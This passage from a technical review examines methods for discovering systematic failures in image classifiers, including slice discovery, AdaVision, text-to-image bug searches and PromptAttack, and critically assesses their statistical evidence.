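The check removes most of the inflation caused by picking out failures, because the researchers chose images by description rather than by the model's answers. It doesn't fully remove the inflation caused by chance. The images came from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so the check may have recounted some of the failures that made a group stand out. The samples were also small. With 15 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 10 points, so a gap of 20 points is only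 two standard errors.

### A clear pattern is not evidence of a fault

Participants judged that their descriptions fitted about 13 of 20 pictures in the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, compared with about 9 of 20 in the groups of random errors. They also found the Domino and PlaneSpot groups easier to describe. Researchers had often treated this kind of coherence as evidence that a method works.

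But the number of fitting pictures was almost unrelated to whether a description was correct (correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues expected this, because the methods look for errors within a group and may return an unrepresentative part of it, as in the giraffe example.

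People also disagreed about what a group showed. Only a quarter of the 40 groups from the two methods, including one of broccoli on pizza, got equivalent descriptions from all three participants. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. If only one person had looked at each group, the list of suspected faults would have depended a good deal on who that person was.

### Choosing a group for errors and similarity together

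Yu and colleagues put similarity directly into the search. Their method, MCSD, starts from the CLIP embeddings of a set of labelled images and finds each image's ten nearest neighbours. It then gives each image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ.

Here lᵢ is the loss, which is high if the model's answer is badly wrong, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours images with large errors. The second favours images that are neighbours of each other, and λ sets how much the second sum counts. The weights can add up to at most a small share of the number of images, usually 1% or 5%, and the images with the highest weights form the group.

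The second sum is related to what Yu and colleagues call manifold compactness, the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the group. Similar images may lie along a curved band in embedding space, with each image close to the next but the two ends far apart. Such a band can count as one group under a measure based on neighbours, but not under one based on how far the images are from their average.

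MCSD avoids the inflation more strictly than the study with 15 people did. Yu and colleagues ran the search on validation images and trained a small network to recognise the resulting group from the embeddings alone. They then used this network to select similar images from a separate test set and measured the model's accuracy on them. The model's errors on the test images therefore didn't affect which images entered the group.

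They did this with several models they had trained in the ordinary way. One recognised blond hair in the CelebA portraits. It correctly classified 76.4% of people with blond hair, but only 33.8% of the group that MCSD found, which appeared to consist of men. For each image in MCSD's group, about eight of its ten nearest neighbours were also in the group, compared with six for Domino. The model's accuracy on Domino's group was almost the same, at 34.6%, but that group was more mixed.

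A model that judged from chest X-rays whether patients were ill was 91.0% accurate for all healthy patients but 63.3% accurate for the group, whose X-rays were all taken from the left side. For a model that detected pedestrians and traffic lights in street scenes, both groups were made up of pictures taken at night.

These tests show that the groups hold up on new images. The descriptions are less certain, because the researchers wrote them after looking at sample pictures, and a high compactness score doesn't make a description correct. A retraining experiment gives some evidence for the descriptions. Yu and colleagues added more images of the kinds they had identified, such as blond men and X-rays from the relevant angles, to the training data. Accuracy on the worst of several labelled patient groups rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% when they added the same number of random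 images. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% for random images.

All of these models had far fewer classes than an ImageNet classifier, and most made many errors for the method to group. The bias against blond men was also already well known. Night scenes, and the women in vintage style that MCSD found among people without blond hair, are closer to what a search for unknown faults should find.

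### Predicting which images will fail

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) groups images by where in the picture a classifier finds its evidence. All the main experiments used injected biases, so they don't show whether the method works on faults from ordinary training. For example, the CelebA training set contained 4,500 blond women but only 500 blond men, and the reverse for people without blond hair. The study is still useful here for how it tested the groups.

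The method needs two more models trained on balanced data, one to recognise hair colour and one to recognise sex. It makes heat maps for these two models and the biased classifier. If the biased classifier's heat map resembles the sex model's in ways the balanced hair model doesn't explain, the classifier is probably using a shortcut (also called a spurious feature). The method describes every image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns of such evidence.

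Achara and colleagues then split the test images in half. On the first half, they learned the patterns and measured the error rate εₖ that goes with each pattern k. For each image j in the second half, they computed a risk

sⱼ = Σₖ πⱼₖεₖ,

where πⱼₖ is the share of pattern k in the image. The riskiest 20% of the second half would contain 20% of the errors if the score were useless. Across five datasets and two types of network, it contained between 31.5% and 73.8%. The patterns can therefore predict errors that played no part in finding them.

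However, a simpler score that doesn't use groups predicted errors better in nine of the ten comparisons. It measures how much the biased classifier's heat map differs from the balanced model's. Grouping may still help people see what kinds of shortcut exist.

The riskiest images also varied between classifiers. When the researchers retrained the same type of network on the same data, pairs of the resulting classifiers shared only 26% to 53% of their riskiest images, compared with 20% expected by chance. A list of images that a classifier is likely to get wrong may therefore be of limited use after retraining.

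To use the method, a tester must already suspect a particular attribute, such as sex or the hospital where an image was taken. Achara and colleagues suggest running a slice discovery method first to find attributes worth investigating.

### Searching beyond the test set

Strong classifiers make very few errors for slice discovery methods to group. EVA-02 makes only about four true errors per ImageNet class on the validation images. AdaVision, which Gao, Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2023), avoids this limit by fetching new images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images. It also lets testers look at more images before settling on a description, which several participants in Johnson and colleagues' study had asked to do.

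The tester begins with a written topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP finds matching pictures, and the classifier under test labels them. The tester then acts as the oracle, marking some of the results as right, wrong or off topic.

The next search looks for pictures that match the topic and also resemble the failures found so far. AdaVision takes up to three pictures on the topic, preferably failures, and averages their embeddings with random weights to get an embedding q_image. It combines this with the embedding of the words, q_topic:

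q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · q_image + [sin(λα) / sin α] · q_topic

The angle between the two embeddings is α, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search stays close to the pictures of failures when λ is near 0 and close to the words when it is near 1. After each round, AdaVision also trains small classifiers on the tester's verdicts so that it can show likely failures first and pictures that are probably off topic last.

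AdaVision uses GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to suggest what to test next. For example, it prompts GPT-3 for unusual varieties of the object or conditions that would make the object hard to see. It also gives GPT-3 the topics that have produced the most failures, so new suggestions tend to resemble them. The tester chooses which suggestions to pursue. Someone has to choose the first topic, but the search can then reach conditions the tester hadn't thought of.

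*GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, also starts with suggestions from a language model. It uses a vision-language model to find the objects that fit each suggestion, then a statistical test to check whether errors are more common among them. It was built for models that locate and outline objects, and it comes with a benchmark of slices that experts defined from such models' actual failures.

### What 40 testers found

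Gao and colleagues gave AdaVision to 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a very large ImageNet classifier that gets 88.4% of the validation images right, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector, and eight tested a captioning program. Each person did one round with the full system and one with a reduced version that searched using only the topic's words and offered no suggestions. Each round lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

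Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full system as with the reduced version. With the full system, 12 of the 40 found at least two topics on which the model often failed, compared with one person with the reduced version. Participants also rated the full system as easier to use.

For ViT-H/14, the topics were bananas and brooms, two classes on which it was about 90% accurate. Participants were told to accept any answer that named something in the picture, so that extra objects wouldn't cause false failures. They found that the classifier associates kitchen counters with microwaves and may label a banana on a counter "microwave" when there is no microwave in the picture. It also associates witches' hats with cauldrons, so it misclassifies some pictures of witches on brooms. Participants testing the object detector found that it misses stop signs and bicycles partly covered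 by snow.

Nobody had injected these faults, and each has a description that a developer can act on. The faults involving the kitchen counter and the witch's hat are of the same kind as the one where a flower causes a classifier to predict "bee".

### Failure rates on fresh images

AdaVision steers its search toward failures, so the failure rate during a session overstates the true rate. To avoid this bias, Gao and colleagues searched LAION-5B again using only each topic's words, excluded images that testers had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that matched the topic.

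They compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes, including lemons, candles and wine bottles, with five topics per class from each method. The AdaVision topics came from participants' sessions and from sessions run by a member of the research team. Domino grouped ImageNet validation images, and a program turned each group into a topic. One version used the language model BERT to fill in a phrase, and the other used OFA, a model that can write captions. These are the average failure rates:

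| Source of the images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain topic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino topics, BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino topics, OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's topics were two to four times as likely to produce a failure as Domino's. Testers found AdaVision's topics using ViT-H/14, but the topics were even harder for ResNet-50, so the weaknesses are not limited to one network.

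Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's topics are barely harder than average, but this depends on the baseline. The ImageNet figure is too high for a fair comparison because it counts correct answers as errors when they name a different object from the label. Domino's topics were about six times as hard for ViT-H/14 as the plain topics, but the plain topics may be too easy, since CLIP tends to return typical views for them. A fair baseline probably lies between the two.

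Domino did much worse here than in Johnson and colleagues' study, and the strength of the classifier may be the main reason. ViT-H/14 gets only about six of the 50 validation images in such a class wrong. When so few errors are divided among five groups, a group's failure rate can easily be due to chance. One of Domino's topics, a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, was clear, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that fitted it.

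Domino also had no person to interpret its groups. Topics that made no sense or did not mention the right object, such as "a photo of setup by banana", made up 61.6% of those produced by the BERT version and 33.3% of those produced by the OFA version. The table leaves these topics out. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people wrote the descriptions, which may explain part of the difference.

### Retraining on the failures

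Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could repair ViT-H/14. They took 20 images from each of the 30 AdaVision topics and trained the classifier a little further on these 600 images. As a comparison, they trained another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six classes from LAION-5B. The table gives the accuracy on images that were not used in this training:

| Test images | Before | 600 ordinary images | 600 AdaVision images |
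|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVision topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| AdaVision topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet validation set | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six classes in five other test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

Before retraining, ViT-H/14 failed on 23% of the Google images, not much lower than its failure rate on the LAION-5B images. The high failure rates therefore don't depend on the collection where testers found the topics.

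The retraining also tests whether the failures share a cause. Accuracy on new images from the AdaVision topics rose by 18.6 points, but retraining on ordinary pictures alone produced more than half of that gain. Only the remaining 8.7 points are evidence that the classifier learned something specific to the topics. Since Gao and colleagues retrained on all 30 topics at once, the result doesn't show which faults the training removed.

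The researchers used control topics to test whether the repair had merely reversed the bias. ViT-H/14 had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, for example, and a careless repair might have taught it never to answer "consommé". The control topics included real consommé, microwaves in kitchens, witches with cauldrons and 16 others. The repaired model's accuracy on these did not fall.

AdaVision can find a fault only if its image collection, LAION-5B, contains suitable pictures and CLIP can retrieve them. CLIP becomes less reliable as descriptions get more complicated, especially when they specify how several objects are related. LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well but may contain too few specialised images, such as medical scans. Gao and colleagues point out that an image generator could replace or supplement the collection.

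## Open-ended search with text-to-image and captioning models

AdaVision can only retrieve pictures that are already on the web, and a person has to work out what the failures have in common. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used existing AI models for both tasks. A text-to-image model generates the test pictures, and a captioning model describes the ones the classifier gets wrong. To test each caption as a hypothesis, the program generates new pictures from it and measures whether the classifier fails on them more often than usual. The search is open-ended because testers don't have to list conditions such as snow or fog in advance.

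### Comparing a caption with a baseline

Let y be the correct class, such as "fly", and let z be a caption, such as "a fly on a flower". The caption counts as a discovery if

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y).

The left side is the classifier's failure rate on pictures of the class that fit the caption. The right side is the baseline, its failure rate on pictures of the class in general. To look for one particular confusion, such as flies that the classifier labels "bee", the program compares how often the classifier gives that wrong answer, which is called the target:

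P(f(x) = t | z, y) > P(f(x) = t | y).

A caption can fit every failure in a group and still not satisfy the inequality. For example, "in focus" might describe every misclassified fly, but also nearly every correctly classified one. The program measures the failure rate on new pictures generated without regard to the classifier's answers, which avoids most of the inflation that comes from selecting failures. A little inflation remains if the program tries many captions and keeps the one with the highest rate.

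Because nobody can sample from all possible pictures of flies, Wiles and colleagues used pictures from Imagen, a Google diffusion model. Both rates therefore describe how the classifier performs on Imagen's pictures of flies.

### From failures to captions

The search has six steps:

1. Imagen generates pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. The classifier labels them. The share it gets wrong is the baseline, and the program keeps the failures.
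3. The program sorts the failures by predicted class and groups those with similar features. This step is optional, but it saves computation.
4. Flamingo, a captioning model from DeepMind, describes the failures in short sentences. Every caption begins with the plain prompt, so it always names the correct class. Three hand-written examples give Flamingo the format, which covers the subject, its position and the background.
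5. Imagen generates new pictures from the caption, and the program measures the failure rate on them.
6. The program tests each sentence of the caption separately with the plain prompt, then tries dropping adjectives from the best one.

One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background. The program shortened this to "it is on a flower".

The definition of failure is lenient. A picture counts as a failure only if the classifier's three highest-scoring classes include neither the correct class nor a close relative. Relatives are classes with the same parent in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For a crayfish, for example, the researchers also accept "spiny lobster" and "king crab". This rule excludes most of the fine-grained errors that dominated ViT-3B's mistakes and makes the failure rates much lower than ordinary error rates.

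### Flies on flowers

Wiles and colleagues tested a public ResNet-50. They picked three classes at random and chose a target for each by hand: "bee" for flies, "snow leopard" for Persian cats and "chainlink fence" for crayfish. For each caption, they generated pictures until the classifier had predicted the target 20 times.

| Class and caption | Any failure | Target answer | Pictures generated |
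|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, plain prompt | 0.48% | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Persian cat, plain prompt | 0.11% | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | 0.0032% | 625,000 |
| Crayfish, plain prompt | 0.93% | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% | 1,200 |

The flower makes the answer "bee" 497 times as frequent. The green background makes "snow leopard" 14 times as frequent, and the net makes "chainlink fence" 3,721 times as frequent. Chance can't explain these increases. With 20 target answers on each side of the comparison, the 95% interval for the flies runs from roughly 270 to 920 times.

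The multiples are so large mainly because the baseline error rates are tiny. The classifier labels only about 0.7% of flies on flowers as "bee", and these errors make up about a fifth of the total increase in failures. The effect is also weaker in better classifiers. The flower multiplied the rate of bee errors by 114 for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and by 13.5 for ViT-B/8, another vision transformer. Even with the flower, ViT-B/8 mislabeled only one in 37,000 flies as a bee.

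Wiles and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies too heavily on the flower. That is likely, but mentioning a flower in the prompt might also change the flies. Many of the flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which have striped bodies and look like bees, so the prompt might produce more striped flies, and the stripes could cause some of the errors. Removing the flower from the same pictures would distinguish between the two explanations. The crayfish errors differ because the net really is in the picture and looks like a fence. The researchers interpret these errors as a failure to pick out the main subject.

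The search is less open-ended than it sounds. The program found the flower, the green background and the net by itself, but a person chose which confusions to investigate. With the plain prompt, 87.3% of the failures on Persian cats were "lynx", so a search that followed the most common error would have investigated the confusion with lynxes.

A human guess also worked better than the program on Persian cats. When the researchers prompted for a Persian cat walking in the snow, the classifier labeled 0.016% of the pictures "snow leopard", five times the rate for a green background. It failed in some way on 8.15% of them. Imagen seldom adds snow to a picture of a cat unless prompted, so the failures in step 2 probably included few or no snowy pictures to caption.

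The researchers ran the search on 36 more pairs of classes, this time counting a failure whenever the classifier's top answer was neither correct nor a close relative. Some results are easy to understand. The classifier mistook 7.35% of flying robins for hummingbirds, compared with 0.0032% of robins in general, and 17.86% of jeeps parked in snow for snowplows, compared with 0.30% of jeeps in general. More puzzlingly, it labelled 41.67% of white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog" and 75% of white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball".

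### When the generator draws the wrong thing

If Imagen draws a bee when the prompt is for a fly, the program counts the classifier's correct answer, "bee", as a failure. To find out how often Imagen draws the wrong thing, Wiles and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 200 classes and checked all 2,000. They found that 3.95% didn't show the intended class, and 1.45% showed something outside the class's WordNet family, which the lenient definition would count as a failure.

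That average is higher than all three baseline failure rates, which range from 0.11% to 0.93%. Let e be the share of a class's pictures that show a wrong object, a the share of those that count as failures, and q the classifier's true failure rate on correct pictures. The program then measures a failure rate of

ea + (1 − e)q.

An accurate classifier will recognise most of the wrong objects, so a is close to 1. If e were 1.45% for Persian cats, the measured rate would be about 1.45% or more, but it was 0.11%. Imagen must therefore draw Persian cats more reliably than the average class. This fits the researchers' observation that Imagen systematically misrepresented only one class, porcupines. If all ten porcupines were wrong, they would make up about a third of the 29 pictures counted in the 1.45%.

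Imagen's mistakes could still account for much or all of the 0.11%. The check can't rule this out, because ten correct pictures of a class are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

The generator's error rate may also change with the caption. Photographs of bees on flowers are very common, so Imagen may be more likely to draw a bee when the prompt includes a flower. If it did so in 0.72% of the pictures, all the "bee" answers would be correct, and the 497-fold rise would come from Imagen's errors rather than the classifier's. Wiles and colleagues print sample pictures but don't report whether a person checked that the 20 pictures classified as bees really show flies, which would take a few minutes.

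Longer prompts also go wrong in other ways. A prompt for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side produced a lemon and no saltshaker. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, searched for such mistakes in generators and found over 247,000 groups of prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets wrong. They link these failures to subjects that are scarce in its training data. A generator's average accuracy on simple prompts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on any one class and caption, especially an unusual one. A tester needs to check a sample of pictures for each caption that the search reports and for the plain prompt.

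Random words are a fairer comparison than a plain prompt, because extra detail of any kind may make a picture harder both to draw and to classify. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) tested words that a search had linked to failures, such as "foggy" and "stretching", against random words. It reports that a ResNet101 misclassified 72.9% of the pictures with the discovered words and 29.3% of those with random words.

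### Repeating the test with other generators

Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish tests with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, using 30 pictures per prompt. The classifier labelled nine of the flies on flowers "bee" and none of the plain flies. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p about 0.002). The number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from none to four, which is weaker evidence (p about 0.11).

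The classifier already misclassified 12 of DALL-E 2's 30 pictures of plain flies, and adding the flower raised this only to 16. The flower therefore affected the kind of mistake much more than the number. The bee rate of 30% is about 40 times the rate on Imagen's pictures, so failure rates depend heavily on the generator.

With Stable Diffusion, failures on crayfish rose from 4 to 16 of 30, but failures on flies rose only from 1 to 2. The researchers call these results similar to those for DALL-E 2. That is fair for crayfish, but one more failure on flies is not evidence of a higher failure rate.

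Trying a second generator is worthwhile because each generator leaves detectable traces in its pictures. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 learned to tell which generator had made a picture. It was still 98.94% accurate on pictures made from a very different set of prompts, and cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them hardly changed its accuracy. If a network can detect such traces, they might also influence its answer about flies. A failure that appears with several generators is less likely to depend on one generator's traces. But generators trained on similar web pictures may also share mistakes, such as drawing bees on flowers. Testing with photographs avoids both the traces and the shared mistakes.

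### Testing the captions on real photographs

Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to collect 30 photographs for each of four queries, and required each photograph to show the correct class. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers "bee", but none of the ordinary flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets "chainlink fence", but none of the ordinary crayfish.

These six photographs show that the errors occur outside generated pictures, but they are much weaker evidence that the flower or the net makes the errors more common. The two-sided p-value is about 0.49 for the flies and 0.11 for the crayfish. Pooling both tests gives no errors in 60 ordinary photographs and six in 60 with the flower or net, with a p-value of about 0.03, so there is probably some increase in at least one of the two cases. The size of the increase is very uncertain, because the four crayfish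 errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 31%, and finding no errors in 30 ordinary photographs doesn't exclude a baseline of several per cent.

A larger sample would have been easy to collect. With no errors among the ordinary photographs, the other group needs at least six errors for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If the classifier labels 7% of flies on flowers "bee", getting six errors would take about 90 photographs per group.

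Wiles and colleagues ran a larger check on the 36 additional pairs. They downloaded the first 100 search results for each prompt and tested five ResNet-50 networks trained from different random starting weights. For six of the pairs, the networks gave the target answer for some photographs, and more often for those found with the discovered caption. They answered "hummingbird" for 1.1% of the robin photographs and 10.3% of the flying robin photographs, and "submarine" for 0.4% of the lighthouse photographs and 2.7% of those with a lighthouse on a small island. The increase for robins, about nine photographs in 100, is unlikely to be chance. It is the paper's best evidence that the search can find a fault that affects real photographs.

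For the other 30 pairs, the networks never gave the target answer, with or without the caption. The researchers suggest that 100 photographs were too few. This is a good explanation for rare errors such as labelling a banana "toucan", but not for the feather boas. If these networks mislabelled 41.67% of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs, 100 photographs should have produced about 40 such errors. The envelopes and ping-pong balls should have produced about 75. Either the search engine returned unsuitable pictures, a possibility nobody seems to have checked, or these failures depend on how Imagen draws the objects. The original ResNet-50 may also have had faults that the other five lacked, although failures usually transferred well between networks of this type.

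Photographs can also be harder to classify than generated pictures. On ImageNet's test photographs, the original classifier failed on 8% of flies, 16% of Persian cats and 18% of crayfish, many times the rates on Imagen's pictures. The researchers think Imagen mostly generates typical examples. A low failure rate on generated pictures therefore doesn't indicate that a classifier will do well on photographs.

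### Thousands of generated failures

To produce failures in bulk, Wiles and colleagues started from ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 real photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. They used Flamingo to caption each photograph and Imagen to generate up to 1,000 pictures per caption. They kept 12,332 pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong and 9,536 that a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, got wrong. Both classifiers had been trained only on ImageNet and scored 76% and 80% on it, respectively.

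About 78% of the ResNet's failures transferred to a second ResNet trained the same way from different random weights. The figure for the two vision transformers was 77%. Only 39% to 53% of the ResNet's failures and 50% to 61% of the transformer's transferred to three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset. Larger networks of the same design tended to make fewer of these errors.

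The lower figures suggest an upper limit on how many of the pictures are unfair. Nearly every good classifier should "fail" on a picture of the wrong object, so such pictures should almost always transfer. If so, they make up at most about 39% of the first set and 50% of the second. The true shares could be far smaller, but the researchers didn't have people check either set.

The generated sets resemble ImageNet's photographs slightly more than ImageNet-A does. Measured against ImageNet's test photographs, the FID score, where lower means more similar, is 48.3 for the ResNet's failures, 53.9 for the transformer's and 56.6 for ImageNet-A. A related measure, the Kernel Inception Distance, gives the same order. ImageNet's training photographs score 2.3, so all three sets are still very different from ordinary ImageNet pictures.

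Wiles and colleagues also looked for the causes of some failures by finding the training photographs with the most similar embeddings. For a mushroom in somebody's hand that a vision transformer labelled "snail", the ten nearest photographs all showed snails, in scenes with skin or grass like those in the test picture. For a flagpole labelled "ski", the nearest photographs showed skis with snow and blue sky. The shared hands and snow suggest specific edits to test, such as taking the hand away. The neighbours' class is less informative, because the classifier bases its prediction on the same embedding and a match is therefore expected.

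The researchers retrained the transformer with 80% of its failing cases mixed into the training data. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.1%. But they did not compare this with retraining on ordinary generated pictures, which alone produced more than half of the gain when Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14. Here, too, the classifier may have learned to handle Imagen's style rather than to ignore hands or snow.

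### What the search is likely to miss

Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that their search is unlikely to find faults that appear only in rare scenes. For example, ImageNet's training data include an image of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which Imagen would almost never generate from a plain prompt.

Imagen also generates some things too often. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but nine of 100 generated crayfish images contained a blue one. Any error on blue crayfish would therefore look about 900 times as important as it is.

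The captions limit the search to faults that people can put into words, and some visible patterns are hard to describe. In one picture, the texture around a crayfish plainly explains why the classifier labelled it "chainlink fence", but Flamingo's caption described the crayfish only as orange, detailed and facing the camera. New pictures made from that caption lack that texture, so the program discards a correct lead. Such losses would be most serious for faults that depend on features without a name, which Dunn and colleagues expect to be common.

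The search is also expensive. Finding a single failing case takes hundreds to thousands of pictures, and measuring the rarest error took 9.1 million.

### Open-ended searches since 2025

Newer programs choose each prompt based on the classifier's previous outputs, which should reduce the number of wasted pictures. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimised the words of a prompt so that Stable Diffusion's pictures raised the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, then described what the pictures had in common. For an ImageNet classifier's "dog sled" class, DEXTER produced pictures for the five most active internal features, none of which involved a sled. A developer could follow this up by testing the classifier on photographs of similar scenes that contain no sled.

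Unlike DEXTER, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, so a tester can use it on a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities. One language model suggests how to change the prompt, based on whether the classifier's confidence has risen or fallen, and another rewrites it. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast image generator, then makes an image from the new prompt. Testing a class can take up to 1,000 rounds of 15 seconds each, or about four hours on two high-end graphics cards.

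UNBOX's experiments cover 30 ImageNet classes with a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16. The main scores measure how closely UNBOX's words match the class's name, captions of the class's training photographs, or the class's validation photographs. For matching the name, UNBOX scored 0.64 with the ResNet50 and 0.49 with the ViT-B/16, compared with 0.03 for random words. These scores reward a correct description of the class, so a program that reported only "snow" for dog sleds would score low for matching the name even though it had found a possible fault. The experiments include no failure rates on ImageNet to compare with a baseline, and the tests for bias use Waterbirds and CelebA, where the biases were already well known.

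*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the logic of the original search. Its program, SAIA, uses the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to propose a feature that a model might rely on, and to generate or edit pictures that test this hypothesis. Editing is an important addition because it can change a feature while leaving most of the picture alone. SAIA then generates a set of new pictures with the feature and a set without it. If the model's scores don't differ enough between the two sets, SAIA revises the hypothesis and tries again, up to ten times.

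Li and colleagues ran their main tests on 130 models with injected faults. They also built ten models that each relied on two features. SAIA identified both features in four of five cases when the model needed them together, but in only one of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. SAIA could have the same problem with an ordinary classifier that has many separate faults.

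SAIA also found apparent faults that nobody had injected. CLIP gave higher scores to scientists in traditional laboratories and to teachers in classrooms, and YOLOv8, an object detector, gave higher scores to pedestrians near crosswalks. A higher score doesn't mean that the model gets the other pictures wrong, so these findings need to be checked by measuring failure rates. Neither model is an ImageNet-trained classifier. Li and colleagues warn that the language model's expectations may limit which hypotheses it generates. SAIA did worse on injected faults that ran against common associations, such as a model that detected aprons better on men.

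*HiBug2* (2025) reports about 500 groups of errors in CLIP's classifications, but much of this research has moved on to models that answer questions about pictures. *DASH* (2025) used a language model to write 50 descriptions per object of scenes that might make a vision-language model report the object when it was absent, then searched the web for matching photographs. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trains a model to write questions and picture prompts that make other models fail.

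Wiles and colleagues, who last revised their paper in May 2023, expected the search to improve as image generators did. Newer generators follow complicated prompts better, which should reduce the number of pictures of the wrong object, but their pictures may be less varied. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 correctly classified 45.5% of real photographs and 79.6% of new pictures from the same generator. One trained on pictures from the much newer Qwen generator scored 9.9% on real photographs and 97.9% on new Qwen pictures. If newer generators produce such clear and typical examples, a plain prompt will produce even fewer failures for a captioning model to describe.

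Generated pictures can roughly indicate how well a classifier will do on photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four recent generators to recreate photographs of eight ImageNet classes of bears and big cats. Among networks trained only on the generated pictures, those that made more errors on generated pictures also tended to make more errors on photographs. The relationship was only directional, so a tester could use generated pictures to decide which suspected faults to examine first, but would still need photographs to measure how often the classifier fails.

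## Searching a fixed list of conditions: PromptAttack

A plain prompt for a Persian cat rarely produces a picture with snow, so a search that starts from plain prompts may never test snow. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, avoid this by having the tester list the conditions in advance. Their program, PromptAttack, turns the list into prompts, generates pictures and measures how well a classifier does under each combination of conditions. They used it to find that several ImageNet classifiers mistake orange minivans in snowy forests for snowplows.

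### From a list to a ranking

Engineers call such a list an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions a system should be able to handle. The list consists of attributes, such as colour and weather, each with a fixed set of values. Choosing one value for each attribute defines a subgroup z, which a template turns into a prompt, for example "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generates 16 images from the prompt.

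If y is the correct class and f_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in it for picture x, the subgroup's risk is

R(z) = median of 1 − f_y(x) over the 16 pictures.

To look for a particular wrong answer t, the program uses the median of f_t(x) instead. Metzen and colleagues chose the median because a few pictures of the wrong object could distort an average. But the median can hide a fault. If a classifier is confidently wrong on five pictures and confidently right on the other 11, the risk is close to zero.

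Naming the conditions in the prompt makes rare combinations appear much more often. The researchers generated 40,000 pictures of cars from prompts that gave equal weight to 100 combinations of colour, background and type, and 40,000 more from a plain prompt. They then used CLIP to estimate which combination each picture showed. Every combination made up at least 0.5% of the pictures from the detailed prompts, where an even share would be 1%, but the rarest made up less than 0.01% of those from the plain prompt.

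### Covering combinations with few tests

Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing needs far fewer, because it only requires every pair of values, or every triple, to appear together in some test. For three attributes with two values each, four of the eight combinations cover every pair:

| Colour | Weather | View |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Snow | Front |
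| Red | Sun | Rear |
| Blue | Snow | Rear |
| Blue | Sun | Front |

Some tests combine red with snow, others red with a rear view, and others snow with a rear view, but none combines all three. These tests would miss a classifier that fails only on red cars seen from behind in snow.

The larger example has ten pairs of attributes, each with 16 possible pairs of values, which makes 160 value pairs in total. Each test covers ten of them, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough if suitably arranged. But any three attributes have 64 possible triples of values, so covering every triple takes at least 64 tests. The 16 tests cover only a quarter of the triples and a sixteenth of the combinations of four values.

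In ordinary software, testing every pair of parameter values often works well. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve at most six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) attribute roughly 40% of a web server's failures to a single value. But estimates of the share of faults that pairwise testing can find range from 50% to 97%, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

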